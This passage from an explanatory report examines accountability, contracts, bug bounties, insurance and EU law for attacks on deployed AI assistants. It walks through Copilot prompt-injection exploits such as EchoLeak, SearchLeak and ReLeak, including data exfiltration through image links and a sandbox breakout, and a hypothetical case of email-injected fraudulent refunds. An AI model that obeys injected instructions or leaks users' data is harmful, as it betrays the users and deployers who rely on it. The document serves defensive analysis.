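- The model provider is accountable for the base model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform provider is accountable for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping customers' processes apart, that limit how far the damage spreads.
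- The application developer is accountable for guardrails, checks on inputs and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal information.
- The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and having a plan for incidents.

The first of these assignments is unusual. AWS and Google do not assign this duty to the model provider in their documents, and Microsoft writes more about filters around the model than about the model's own resistance to attacks.

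This duty is also weak, because CoSAI sets no limit on how susceptible a model can be. As evidence, it asks model providers for documents such as model cards and adversarial test results, so a provider whose model has a high attack success rate could comply by reporting it honestly. CoSAI says it does not define consequences for failures. It leaves enforcement, liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and company policy, and advises organisations to settle these matters in their contracts with suppliers.

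### Where the framework contradicts itself

CoSAI does not consistently follow its own rule of one accountable party. Its main table shows who looks after each of the five layers under four kinds of service: finished applications, managed platforms, platforms for agents, and rented infrastructure. "Customer-owned" means that the customer is fully accountable and the provider offers no default controls. "Provider-managed" means that the provider owns and operates the layer. These labels contradict each other, yet the table gives both to the same layer in seven of its 20 combinations, including every layer of rented infrastructure. The provider's entry is "provider-managed" in all 20, so it does not show how duties shift between kinds of service.

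The drafters may have meant that the provider manages only its own part of each layer. The appendix supports this reading. For the platform layer of rented infrastructure, it makes the customer responsible for the operating system, the software that runs the model, the guardrails and the monitoring, and the provider responsible for the computers, storage and networking. These lists are much more useful than the main table for a company that wants to use the framework in negotiations.

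Further exceptions apply to agents, which CoSAI grades from level 0 (the system only supplies information) to level 5 (it makes decisions across different areas and people review them afterwards). At levels 2 and 3, where people approve or supervise the agent's work, the application developer is accountable for its behaviour. At levels 4 and 5, the developer shares accountability with the company that supplies the agent platform. Sharing is reasonable because the platform has more influence at these levels, but it leaves two parties accountable for the same behaviour.

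The same problem affects the text that enters a model. On a managed platform, CoSAI makes the customer responsible for what users type, but the customer and provider share responsibility for documents that the system retrieves. The same email from the fraudster could count as either. If the retailer's software passes it straight to the model, it resembles user input and would be the retailer's responsibility. If the assistant finds it while searching the support inbox, the retailer and provider share responsibility.

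### The framework applied to the fraudulent refund

The table applies CoSAI's chatbot example to the retailer, assuming the fraudster's email has caused the assistant to pay a refund the shop did not owe.

| Component | Accountable party | Part in the fraudulent refund |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Model provider | The model accepted a line in an email as a supervisor's approval |
| Hosting | Platform provider | None, because the servers and access controls worked correctly |
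| Assistant software | Retailer, as application developer | No filter caught the email, and the model could issue refunds unchecked |
| Refund rules and incident plan | Retailer, as deploying organisation | Nobody had decided which refunds need an employee's approval |

The retailer appears twice because it both built the assistant and deployed it. If it had bought a finished assistant from a software company, that company would be accountable for the software, but the retailer would still have to set the refund rules.

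Under both CoSAI's and AWS's divisions of duties, the retailer must filter the emails, limit the assistant's powers and prepare for failures. CoSAI also requires that people be able to intervene immediately in anything an autonomous agent does, so the retailer would have to build an override and decide who may use it.

The two divisions differ mainly in what the retailer can ask of others. Under CoSAI's division, the retailer can ask the model provider for test results and known weaknesses, and expect the provider to work on those weaknesses. But it could not use the framework to recover the money.

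### Flaws that only Microsoft could repair

The division is simpler in practice when the attack is on a finished product. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, can search a user's emails and documents. In January 2025 researchers at the start-up Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a way to steal this information by sending the user an email, without the user having to click on anything. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Copilot read hidden instructions in the email while scanning the user's messages. It then retrieved sensitive information, passed it to the attacker and concealed where the instructions had come from.

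Customers could not have fixed this flaw, because the prompts, the filters and the software that displays Copilot's answers all belong to Microsoft. The company fixed it on its own systems and said that customers did not need to act and that none had been affected. The repair took five months, because Microsoft tried a first fix in April but found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, considered that very long for such a flaw, but attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since finding and briefing the right teams at Microsoft took time.

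Researchers have since reported several more flaws in Copilot products. The press has covered some of them repeatedly under different headlines, so the table lists each flaw only once.

| Name | Product | What the victim had to do | Reported and fixed | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Nothing | Early 2025 to mid-2025 | Aim Security |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Click a link | August 2025 to January 2026 | Varonis |
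| ChatMate | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Upload a document | February to April 2026 | Rubrik |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Click a link | Fixed by June 2026 | Varonis |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Click a link | December 2025 to August 2026 | Varonis |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Nothing | July–August to September–November 2026 | Cato AI Labs |

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Windows Central's *A "critical" Microsoft Copilot exploit exposes AI gullibility* and the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describe SearchLeak. Another entry in the OECD's incident database, *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, describes CoSnitch, and its AI-generated summary names both Copilot Personal and Microsoft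 365 Copilot. Kantra's *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data* (2026) names only Copilot Personal, the free consumer version. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Copilot revealed its own flaw, one link read your inbox* (2026) counts CoSnitch as the third Copilot flaw that Varonis found in 2026, which matches the table if the count includes Reprompt, fixed that January.

SearchLeak shows how prompt injection can combine with ordinary software flaws. According to The Next Web, the attacker sends a link to a genuine Microsoft address, with instructions in the part that normally holds a search query. When the victim clicks, Copilot follows the instructions, searches the victim's mailbox, and puts what it finds, such as a login code, into the address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text only after Copilot had finished writing,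 and by then the browser had requested the image. The browser could load images only from approved sites, but these included Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The attacker therefore used a Bing feature that fetches images from other sites, and Bing delivered the code to the attacker's server.

Varonis advised Copilot's customers to watch for suspicious links and to reduce how much Copilot can search. Both measures limit the damage, and deciding what Copilot may search is a customer's duty in all of these documents. But only Microsoft could fix the timing of its safeguard or change what Bing would fetch.

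The repairs have not removed the underlying weakness. After EchoLeak, Microsoft restricted the sites from which a browser could load images, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks got around such restrictions by sending the data through Microsoft's own services. Another ReLeak attack made Copilot write the data into a link in a document, and a Microsoft background service then visited the link. In the third, Copilot ran code that sent the data out directly, although Microsoft had designed the environment where the code ran to block access to outside networks.

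Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* traces all three to Copilot's failure to reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Microsoft had trained or equipped Copilot to resist injected instructions. Copilot refused a direct command from the researchers but complied when they presented the same command as a routine business requirement. Microsoft can make attacks harder by closing each route by which data leaves, but the model still follows some injected text, and researchers have kept finding other routes.

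Cato AI Labs, which includes the team that found EchoLeak, complained that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells security products and benefits from this conclusion, but the three working attacks support it. Microsoft's response times do not show a clear trend. According to the dates in Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Microsoft fixed all three flaws within four months of the reports, whereas CoSnitch took eight. Neither Microsoft nor the researchers reported any sign that criminals had used EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch or ReLeak before they were fixed.

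ChatMate also depended on a conventional flaw, a weakness in the Azure software that runs Copilot's code in an isolated environment. Hidden instructions in a document directed Copilot to use this weakness to break out of that environment. The attacker could then send the victim's Copilot questions and read its answers. Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers within about two months and paid the researchers $48,000.

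### When Microsoft counts an attack as a vulnerability

A provider is more likely to repair what it recognises as a vulnerability. Microsoft (2023) published severity criteria for AI systems to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common way to judge reports. A 2019 guide to sorting such reports, by Marshall and colleagues, supplemented Microsoft's existing criteria for software flaws.

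In a November 2024 version of the criteria, Microsoft treats prompt injection and adversarial examples the same way. Microsoft rates an attack as critical if the attacker can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on another user's behalf, without that user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating falls to important. If the attack only influences the model's output, Microsoft calls it a content-related issue and assesses it separately.

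Under these criteria, a lack of robustness is not in itself a security vulnerability. Microsoft illustrates adversarial examples with an altered image that a classifier mislabels, but a wrong label with no further effect would not receive a security rating. Extracting a model's confidential weights, which mainly harms the provider, is rated critical, but system prompt extraction is out of scope however sensitive the contents, so the retailer should not put passwords or other secrets in its system prompt.

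Microsoft treats the criteria as guidelines. It rated SearchLeak critical even though it required a click. SearchLeak scored only 6.5, or medium, on CVSS, a widely used scale from 0 to 10.

A dispute in January 2026 concerned four issues that the security engineer John Russell had reported in Copilot. Microsoft declined to treat any of them as vulnerabilities. According to TecnetOne, a security company, one was a set of prompt injections that made Copilot reveal its system prompt. Another let users get around Copilot's limits on file types by converting a forbidden file to base64, a format that represents any file as plain text, before uploading it.

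According to Mynavi News's summary of an article by the website BleepingComputer, Microsoft explained that reports can fall out of scope when an attack does not cross a security boundary, affects only the attacker's own environment, or reveals information that needs little protection. Another researcher agreed with Russell that the upload problem was a vulnerability, while others thought it was only a failure to check inputs. BleepingComputer concluded that the two sides were using different definitions. The researchers call something a vulnerability if it creates a risk, while Microsoft requires a clear breach of a security boundary.

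Microsoft's position matches its published criteria and is reasonable for deciding which reports need urgent repairs. A user who tricks Copilot into revealing its system prompt has not obtained anyone else's emails. But a trick that is harmless in one person's own session may become one step in an attack on somebody else, as the flaws that made up SearchLeak did. A company that rejects reports until someone demonstrates the complete attack may lose time it could have spent on repairs. More important for a deployer, "no known vulnerabilities" may only mean that nobody has demonstrated an attack that meets the provider's definition.

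### What bug bounties pay for

Many companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. These bug bounties show which attacks a company most wants to hear about, although it may also fix problems its bounty does not cover.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of Copilot, pays $250 to $30,000, and sometimes more, for reports of security flaws. As of May 2026, the usual maximum for manipulating a model's response, which includes prompt injection, is $8,000, while a flaw that lets an attacker insert and run code can earn $30,000. Microsoft generally does not pay for prompt injections that affect only the attacker, leaks of the system prompt or content-related issues. In September 2025, it removed the award for tampering with a model's training.

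The programme also excludes vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models, which Microsoft tells researchers to report to OpenAI. This follows CoSAI's separation of the application from the base model, but it can leave no one responsible for a problem. A researcher who shows that a model tends to follow injected text, but doesn't use this to steal anything through Copilot, may get no payment from either company.

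A separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026 and was open only to participants in a hacking event. Microsoft directs other reports to its remaining programmes. The company is extending bounties to all its products and to other companies' code, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*.

The best evidence about other companies comes from *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which covers the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, as of August 2025. Ninety-six of the companies (36%) had no public way to report a vulnerability, and only 48 mentioned AI in their policies. Among companies whose main product was a data science and machine learning platform, 68% had no reporting channel, compared with 8% of model providers. Piao and colleagues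 note that outsiders often have less access to those platforms than to a public chatbot, which reduces the danger.

They also counted how many policies accepted or excluded particular attacks.

| Attack | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |

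These numbers are small because most companies do not mention the attacks. Only five policies address adversarial examples, the attack that researchers have studied longest in image classifiers. A customer of a prediction service is therefore unlikely to learn from the provider's policy whether the provider considers a fooled classifier a fault.

Providers gave several reasons for excluding attacks. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that "fully mitigating may be completely infeasible". OpenAI excluded some issues because they "cannot be fixed directly", and Meta excluded results that researchers could not reproduce consistently. GitHub said it accepted some low risks to make its product easier to use. These are sensible reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, since an attacker can reword a successful one endlessly and a company might learn little from paying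 for each version. They are weaker reasons for refusing reports altogether. Some companies take these reports through a separate channel, and Google has a dedicated one for abuse of its products.

Harsher accounts come largely from security companies. An employee of one wrote in Security Boulevard that AI vendors "almost universally" answered the company's reports with "It's not our problem". In the writer's experience, vendors accepted responsibility for the model but not for prompt injections or flaws in the surrounding software. This does not fit Microsoft's repairs to Copilot or the policies that Piao and colleagues examined, where ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted it. The vendors may have seen the reported attacks as user error, and companies that sell protection have an interest in presenting vendors as careless. A vendor can also accept prompt injection in its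 policy and still reject most individual reports, which a study of policies would not reveal.

Tenable, another security company, reported in *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* that text in a file's name could inject instructions into GitHub's coding assistant. The vendor replied that this was not a security issue because a feature called Workspace Trust should prevent the attack. The feature restricts what the editor does in folders the user has not marked as trusted, which makes the user responsible for judging which folders are safe. Tenable also had trouble finding out where to send the report. GitHub accepted reports only through an outside platform that Tenable said it could not use, and Tenable eventually submitted the finding to Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

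### Flaws in what the customer built

When customers build their own assistants with Microsoft's tools, they have to do more of the repair themselves. Copilot Studio lets people assemble an agent without writing code and connect it to company data. In July 2025 the security company Zenity published an attack on its own copy of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. Zenity sent the copy an email containing injected instructions, and it replied with customer data. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) cautions against exaggerated reports by security researchers but describes this one as sobering.

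Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) demonstrates that an injected prompt can make an agent reveal credit card details and book a trip for $0. Microsoft could make the model better at resisting the prompt, but the designer gave the agent access to the card details and the power to change a price, and can remove both without waiting for Microsoft.

Microsoft's rules for the event bounty reflected this division by excluding vulnerabilities in any "user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation". The retailer's assistant would be in the same category on any provider's platform. Someone who discovered that a false approval in an email triggers a refund would have to tell the retailer. The retailer would need a way to receive the report, someone able to switch off the assistant's access to payments, and a contact at the model provider.

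## What do contracts, certifications and insurance promise?

The Coalition for Secure AI leaves liability to contracts, so the retailer's chance of recovering the fraudulent refunds depends largely on the terms it accepted when it opened its account. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all promise business customers some protection against copyright and similar claims, but none of them promises in its main agreements that a model will resist attack.

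### The standard terms

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the main business agreements of OpenAI and Google Cloud.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about the quality of the service | None | It will materially match its documentation | None |
| Promise that the model resists attack | None | None | None |
| Limit on most claims | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
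| Outsiders' claims that the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer covers | Its inputs and prohibited uses | Its application, inputs, outputs and breaches of the agreement | Its application, data and prohibited uses |
| Notice of changes | 30 days for most new terms | Notice of updates that materially reduce what the service can do | 12 months before ending a service or making an API incompatible with existing software |
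| Limits on testing | No reverse engineering | No model extraction or bypassing of safety measures | No attempts to extract source code |

The OpenAI column follows the version of 1 May 2025. A newer version, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has the same 12-month limit, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The Google column follows a version from before October 2025, when Google extended the terms to its Workspace office software. In its list of changes, Google Cloud describes the change to the liability limit only as adding Workspace. Google revised the terms again on 12 October 2026. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, the restrictions on use now also apply to AI agents, and customers must cover claims that arise when an agent breaks those restrictions.

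Anthropic supplies its service "as is", so the customer accepts it with any faults. Anthropic disclaims any promise that outputs are accurate or free of errors. The customer must judge whether the outputs suit its purpose and where a person should review them.

OpenAI promises a little more than that, namely that its service will match its documentation "in all material respects", and the documentation includes what OpenAI publishes. The retailer might argue that this covers a system card in which OpenAI reports that few prompt injections succeed. But that report also implies that some attacks will work, so a successful attack is consistent with it. The retailer would have to show that the true failure rate was materially worse than the published one under the same conditions. OpenAI also declines to guarantee that it will correct defects.

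A customer probably could not rely on a salesperson's assurance that the model blocks prompt injection, because Anthropic and OpenAI both treat the written agreement, with the documents it incorporates, as the whole agreement.

Nor would a service-level agreement, the part of a cloud contract that guarantees things such as uptime. The service answered the fraudster's email without a server error, so the request would count as a success.

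### What the retailer could recover

Suppose the retailer pays its provider $1,000 a month. After a year, fraudsters trick the assistant into paying 1,500 refunds of $40 each, a loss of $60,000. To recover any of this under the contract, the retailer would have to identify a promise that the provider broke, and the standard terms contain few that would apply.

Some definitions make the retailer's position worse. OpenAI counts anyone who uses a customer's application as an "end user", and makes the customer responsible for what end users do through it. A fraudster who emails the retailer's assistant is arguably an end user. The refund request the model wrote is an output, and OpenAI accepts no liability for outputs. Under Anthropic's terms, the fraudulent email is probably the retailer's input, because the retailer's software submitted it.

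The retailer would also have to show that its loss was direct, because all three companies exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. It could argue that the refunds are a direct loss, since it paid the money to fraudsters. The provider could reply that its model only produced text, and that the retailer lost money because it had connected the model to a payment system. The agreements do not settle whether such refunds count as a direct loss.

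Even if the retailer won on every point, it could recover only $12,000, a fifth of its loss. If the attack had come a month after launch, the limit would have been $1,000, because all three companies count only fees already paid. A limit based on fees suits this kind of service badly, because the retailer might pay one cent to have an email read but can lose $40 from a single wrong answer.

The limit on liability has exceptions. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes OpenAI's current terms, which lift the limit for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Gross negligence means carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake, and would be hard to prove against a company that tests its models and publishes their weaknesses. Google's exceptions include fraud. Anthropic's only express exception is for third-party claims that each side has agreed to cover, and it applies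 its limit even to its own negligence, as far as the law allows.

OpenAI treats a breach of its own security commitments differently. In the May 2025 version, a customer could claim indirect losses after such a breach, though still only up to the 12-month limit. These commitments concern the "administrative, technical, or physical security features" of the service. A fraudster who sends a persuasive email has not defeated any of these features if OpenAI's servers and access controls worked properly.

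The providers' indemnities do not cover the refunds either, because they apply to third-party claims against the retailer, and the refunds are the retailer's own loss. If the assistant had instead leaked shoppers' addresses and the shoppers had sued the retailer, the indemnities would still not have applied, because they cover only intellectual property claims. If the shoppers had sued OpenAI or Google over the retailer's application, the retailer might have had to pay for the provider's defence.

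Even the protection for intellectual property has conditions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, withdraw cover for outputs if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features, and give no indemnity for test versions of the company's services. An April 2026 list by Google Cloud (2026), since replaced, extended additional cover to Gemini and other Google models, but only in their generally available versions. A deployer who tries an early version of a model may therefore have less legal protection as well as a less tested product.

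OpenAI's November terms are most explicit about its own agent features, one of which it calls "dots". Customers are responsible for what these agents do and buy, and must set limits on the agents and supervise them. They must also raise payment errors with their bank or payment provider. If a malicious web page tricked an agent into buying the wrong stock for the retailer, OpenAI would expect the retailer to deal with the loss.

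An attack could also leave the retailer without its assistant. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access when it reasonably believes that someone is attacking its services, and it accepts no liability for losses the suspension causes. OpenAI may suspend access when an end user's activity creates a security risk. Both policies protect other customers, but the retailer would need another way to answer its emails during a suspension.

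IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* cites a survey by G2, a software marketplace, in which 82% of 1,035 decision-makers reported an incident with an agent. This figure includes hallucinations and compliance problems, so it does not show how often attackers succeed. Tim Sanders of G2 expects liability to fall on the companies that use agents, but not necessarily on AI providers, and the standard terms also suggest this.

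### What the US government obtained

Companies seldom publish the contracts they negotiate, so it is hard to know what terms determined buyers get. One exception is a version of OpenAI's agreement approved on 30 April 2026 by the US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The table compares it with the standard version of May 2025.

| Subject | Standard agreement | Federal agreement |
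|---|---|---|
| Material reduction in the service | OpenAI gives notice and the customer may leave | The government must consent first |
| Material change to the agreement | Normally takes effect after 30 days' notice | Both sides must sign |
| Discontinued service | No specific refund | Refund of unused fees |
| Outsiders' claims about the customer's application | The customer covers OpenAI | No such duty |
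| Disputes | Mostly arbitration | Procedures for federal contracts |
| Promise about quality | Matches the documentation | The same |
| Limit on most claims | 12 months' fees | The same, with added exceptions such as fraud |

The government gained real control over changes, but OpenAI still promised nothing about robustness and kept its liability limit. A federal agency whose assistant paid money to a fraudster would face much the same difficulties as the retailer. Some of the differences may come from OpenAI's January 2026 revision of its standard terms rather than from the government.

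A private company cannot expect the same concessions as the federal government. According to an addendum to the federal agreement, OpenAI changed some terms because they conflicted with procurement law. The retailer has no comparable law to rely on, and it may spend too little for a provider to negotiate with it.

The right to refuse a "material reduction" might also not cover a loss of robustness. If a new model is easier to attack than the one it replaces, as GPT-5.5 was, a customer could call this a reduction. OpenAI could answer that the new model does everything the old one did, and much of it better. A buyer who cares about robustness should therefore name it in the contract as something the provider may not reduce.

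### Clauses a deployer could ask for

A useful clause requires something that both sides can check later. "The provider will maintain a robust model" is hard to check because the parties could disagree about what it means. The table gives more precise examples, with illustrative figures for the retailer.

| Subject | What the provider would agree to | How the retailer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Supply attack success rates for each new version, with the methods and number of attempts | Read the report before switching |
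| Notice of changes | Give 60 days' notice before changing the model, its filters or its default settings | Repeat its own tests regularly |
| Fixed version | Keep the chosen version available for 12 months | Record the version used for each answer |
| Incidents | Warn the retailer within 72 hours of confirming a serious new attack on its version | Compare the warning with later public reports |
| Investigations | Name a contact, preserve records and explain its findings within 10 working days | See whether the records and explanation arrive |
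| Testing | Allow specified attacks from specified accounts | Keep the written permission |
| Liability | Pay up to $500,000 for losses from manipulated outputs | Check the definitions before signing |

Customers need enough notice to act on it. Under OpenAI's standard terms, a customer who learns that an update materially reduces the service has five business days to decide whether to leave. The retailer could hardly test the new version and choose a replacement in that time. Google gives 12 months' notice, but only when it ends a service or makes an API incompatible with existing software. A new model that accepts the same requests but is easier to fool might not qualify. Google also makes an exception for changes that address a material security risk, which is sensible because customers benefit from quick repairs.

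Keeping a fixed version of the model lets the retailer rely on its earlier tests, but it also preserves the model's weaknesses while attackers learn about them, and newer models are often more robust. The retailer should therefore ask for the right to keep a version without being obliged to. The clause should cover filters as well as the model, because the provider could change how the service responds to an attack by changing the filters alone.

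The standard terms place the duty to report problems mainly on the customer. For example, Anthropic asks customers to tell it promptly if someone has compromised their account, but its main terms do not commit it to warning them about newly discovered ways to manipulate its models. Such warnings would help the retailer because attacks often transfer between models.

OpenAI normally deletes a customer's content within 30 days of the agreement ending, so a retailer that cancels its account during a dispute might lose evidence it needs. The retailer should keep its own copies of emails, outputs and refund requests and, before cancelling, ask the provider to preserve the rest.

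Permission to test matters because some tests may break the standard terms. OpenAI prohibits customers from bypassing its safety measures, which is what a jailbreak test attempts. A customer who breaks this rule could face a claim for indirect losses, which the agreement otherwise excludes for both sides. Sending the retailer's assistant a fake refund request seems less likely to cause trouble because it tests the retailer's own rule, but OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. In December 2025, Google clarified its customers' rights to run benchmark tests, but permission to measure a service's performance may not include permission to attack it, so a tester should still ask.

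The higher liability limit is probably the hardest clause to obtain, and careless wording could make it worthless. Many businesses would ask for a higher limit for "security breaches". If the contract defines a breach as unauthorised access to the provider's systems, a fraudulent refund will not qualify, because nobody broke in. The clause should name prompt injection and list money paid out because of it as a direct loss. A fixed sum is also better for a small customer than a multiple of its fees, since a limit of twice the annual fees would let the retailer recover at most $24,000.

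A contract that guaranteed a maximum attack success rate would need to allow for chance variation in test results. If the limit were 2% in a test of 1,000 attacks, the model would pass with 20 successful attacks and fail with 21, although chance alone could easily produce that difference. The contract could, for example, require a second test when the result is close. An independent tester could keep the attacks secret so that the provider could not train its model on them, but a provider may not want to promise a result on a test it cannot see.

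Public buyers in Europe can start from model clauses for buying AI, which the EU's Public Buyers Community updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The parties must settle liability elsewhere in their contract. They also have to fill in the details, and a buyer who leaves them vague will have trouble proving that the supplier failed to meet the requirement.

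Whether a special clause applies can also depend on where the parties write it down. OpenAI disregards any terms in a customer's own purchase order. Special clauses belong in the order form that both sides accept, which takes priority over the rest of the agreement. Anthropic requires a written amendment signed by both sides. The retailer should save dated copies of every document, because providers change them often. Google, for example, listed changes to its service-specific terms on 11 dates between January and July 2026.

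Buying through a reseller changes whom the retailer deals with but does not necessarily let it claim more in damages. Google Cloud bases its liability limit on what the customer pays the reseller, and excludes damages that the customer has already claimed from the reseller for the same event.

### What certificates examine

Large providers share audit reports, but the auditors do not normally attack the model. Anthropic offers its customers SOC 2 Type II reports, and OpenAI supplies its latest audit reports once a year on written request.

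Security is always part of a SOC 2 audit, and the provider can add subjects such as availability and privacy. If a provider claims that it removes former employees' access within a day, the auditor might pick some people who left during the year and check when their accounts were closed. If the provider also listed adversarial testing among its security measures, the auditor would check that the tests took place, but not necessarily that the model did well in them.

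ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is specifically about AI, but it sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI rather than for how a model performs. The organisation must assess its risks, decide how to treat them, assign responsibilities and review the results. A provider could identify prompt injection as a risk, take reasonable measures, accept the remaining risk and be certified. A company that does this is more likely to notice problems, but two certified providers could still have models with very different attack success rates.

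Some newer schemes include testing with attacks. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced in 2025, calls for outside testers to try adversarial inputs, so it is more relevant to the retailer than a certificate that covers only management. The company has a reason to want realistic tests because it also arranges insurance for agents, and insurers lose money when agents fail. But it also earns money by attracting customers, who would prefer tests that are easier to pass.

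A certificate of this kind still applies to a particular product. If a software company certifies its support agent, the testers examine that agent with its own tools and instructions. The retailer's assistant could run on the same model and fail the same tests, because the retailer wrote a different system prompt and gave the assistant access to payments. Before relying on any certificate, the retailer should find out which product and version the testers attacked, when they attacked it and what counted as a pass.

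The retailer may also need permission to pass on what it receives. OpenAI treats its audit reports as confidential, and lets customers share confidential information only with people who need it, such as employees and contractors. An insurer that wants to see the report might not qualify.

### Whether insurance would pay

Ordinary insurance policies might not cover the fraudulent refunds. A cyber policy often covers losses from unauthorised access to a company's systems, but the fraudster only sent an email to a public address. A crime policy may cover payments that an employee makes after being deceived, but the assistant is not an employee. General liability insurance mainly covers injury or damage to other people, and the retailer lost its own money. Policies differ, and an insurer might pay under one of them, but the retailer should not assume that wording about deceived people also applies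 to software.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. These would probably make no difference to the refunds, but they could matter if the assistant gave a customer dangerous advice about a product or made a false and damaging statement about someone. A deployer should check for them at each renewal.

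Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at the Lloyd's market in London, that can pay when an AI product performs much worse than expected. Insurers need a measurement of the system's initial performance to price such a policy, so the deployer has a reason to test it properly.

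Performance insurance may still not cover a deliberate attack. Suppose the retailer's assistant normally handles 95% of emails correctly, and the policy pays if this falls below 90%. If the assistant receives 100,000 emails in a month and fraudsters use 1,500 of them to obtain refunds, its accuracy falls by at most 1.5 percentage points. The retailer loses $60,000, but the policy doesn't pay because accuracy is still above 90%. To cover this loss, the policy would have to base payment on attacks or the money lost to them, not only on average accuracy.

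Sanders advises companies that use agents to ask their lawyers about insurance against data leaks. The retailer could also describe the fraudulent refund to its insurer and ask for written confirmation of which policy would pay, how much, and what safeguards the insurer requires. An insurer that pays a claim can normally try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, but here the terms of the retailer's contract would also apply to the insurer, including the limit of 12 months' fees.

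## What does the law require of providers and deployers?

The retailer's contract gives it little chance of recovering the fraudulent refunds, and legislation does not yet add much. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems, such as recruiting tools, to resist attack, but it does not class a refund assistant as high-risk. A new EU law on defective products applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injuries and damaged property, not companies that have paid a fraudster.

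Under the AI Act, a model and the finished system that contains it each have a provider. The system provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under their own name, even if another company supplies the model. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work. The retailer built and uses its own refund assistant, so it is both the assistant's system provider and its deployer.

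### Which rules apply in December 2026

The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start at different times. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first rules for high-risk systems were due to start.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for providers of general-purpose models, and adversarial testing of the most capable ones |
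| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those model providers, and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that lack adequate safeguards against producing certain sexual images |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) names credit checks, education, biometrics and the pricing of life and health insurance among the other listed uses. Answering complaints and paying refunds are not on the list, so the high-risk rules will not cover the retailer's assistant. The retailer's main duty under the Act is to tell customers they are dealing with an AI system.

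The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As Legal 500 points out, the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear, so companies should not plan on a further extension.

Many systems already on the market before these dates will be exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. If a company sells one unit in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A company could launch a fragile recruiting tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years. This might be difficult if the tool relies on a hosted model, because the model provider will eventually withdraw the old version, and switching to a new one might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

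### How Article 15 deals with attacks

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. It uses "robustness" to mean resistance to errors and faults, such as a broken sensor or a date typed in the wrong format, and covers adversarial robustness under cybersecurity. The system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the system's provider must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

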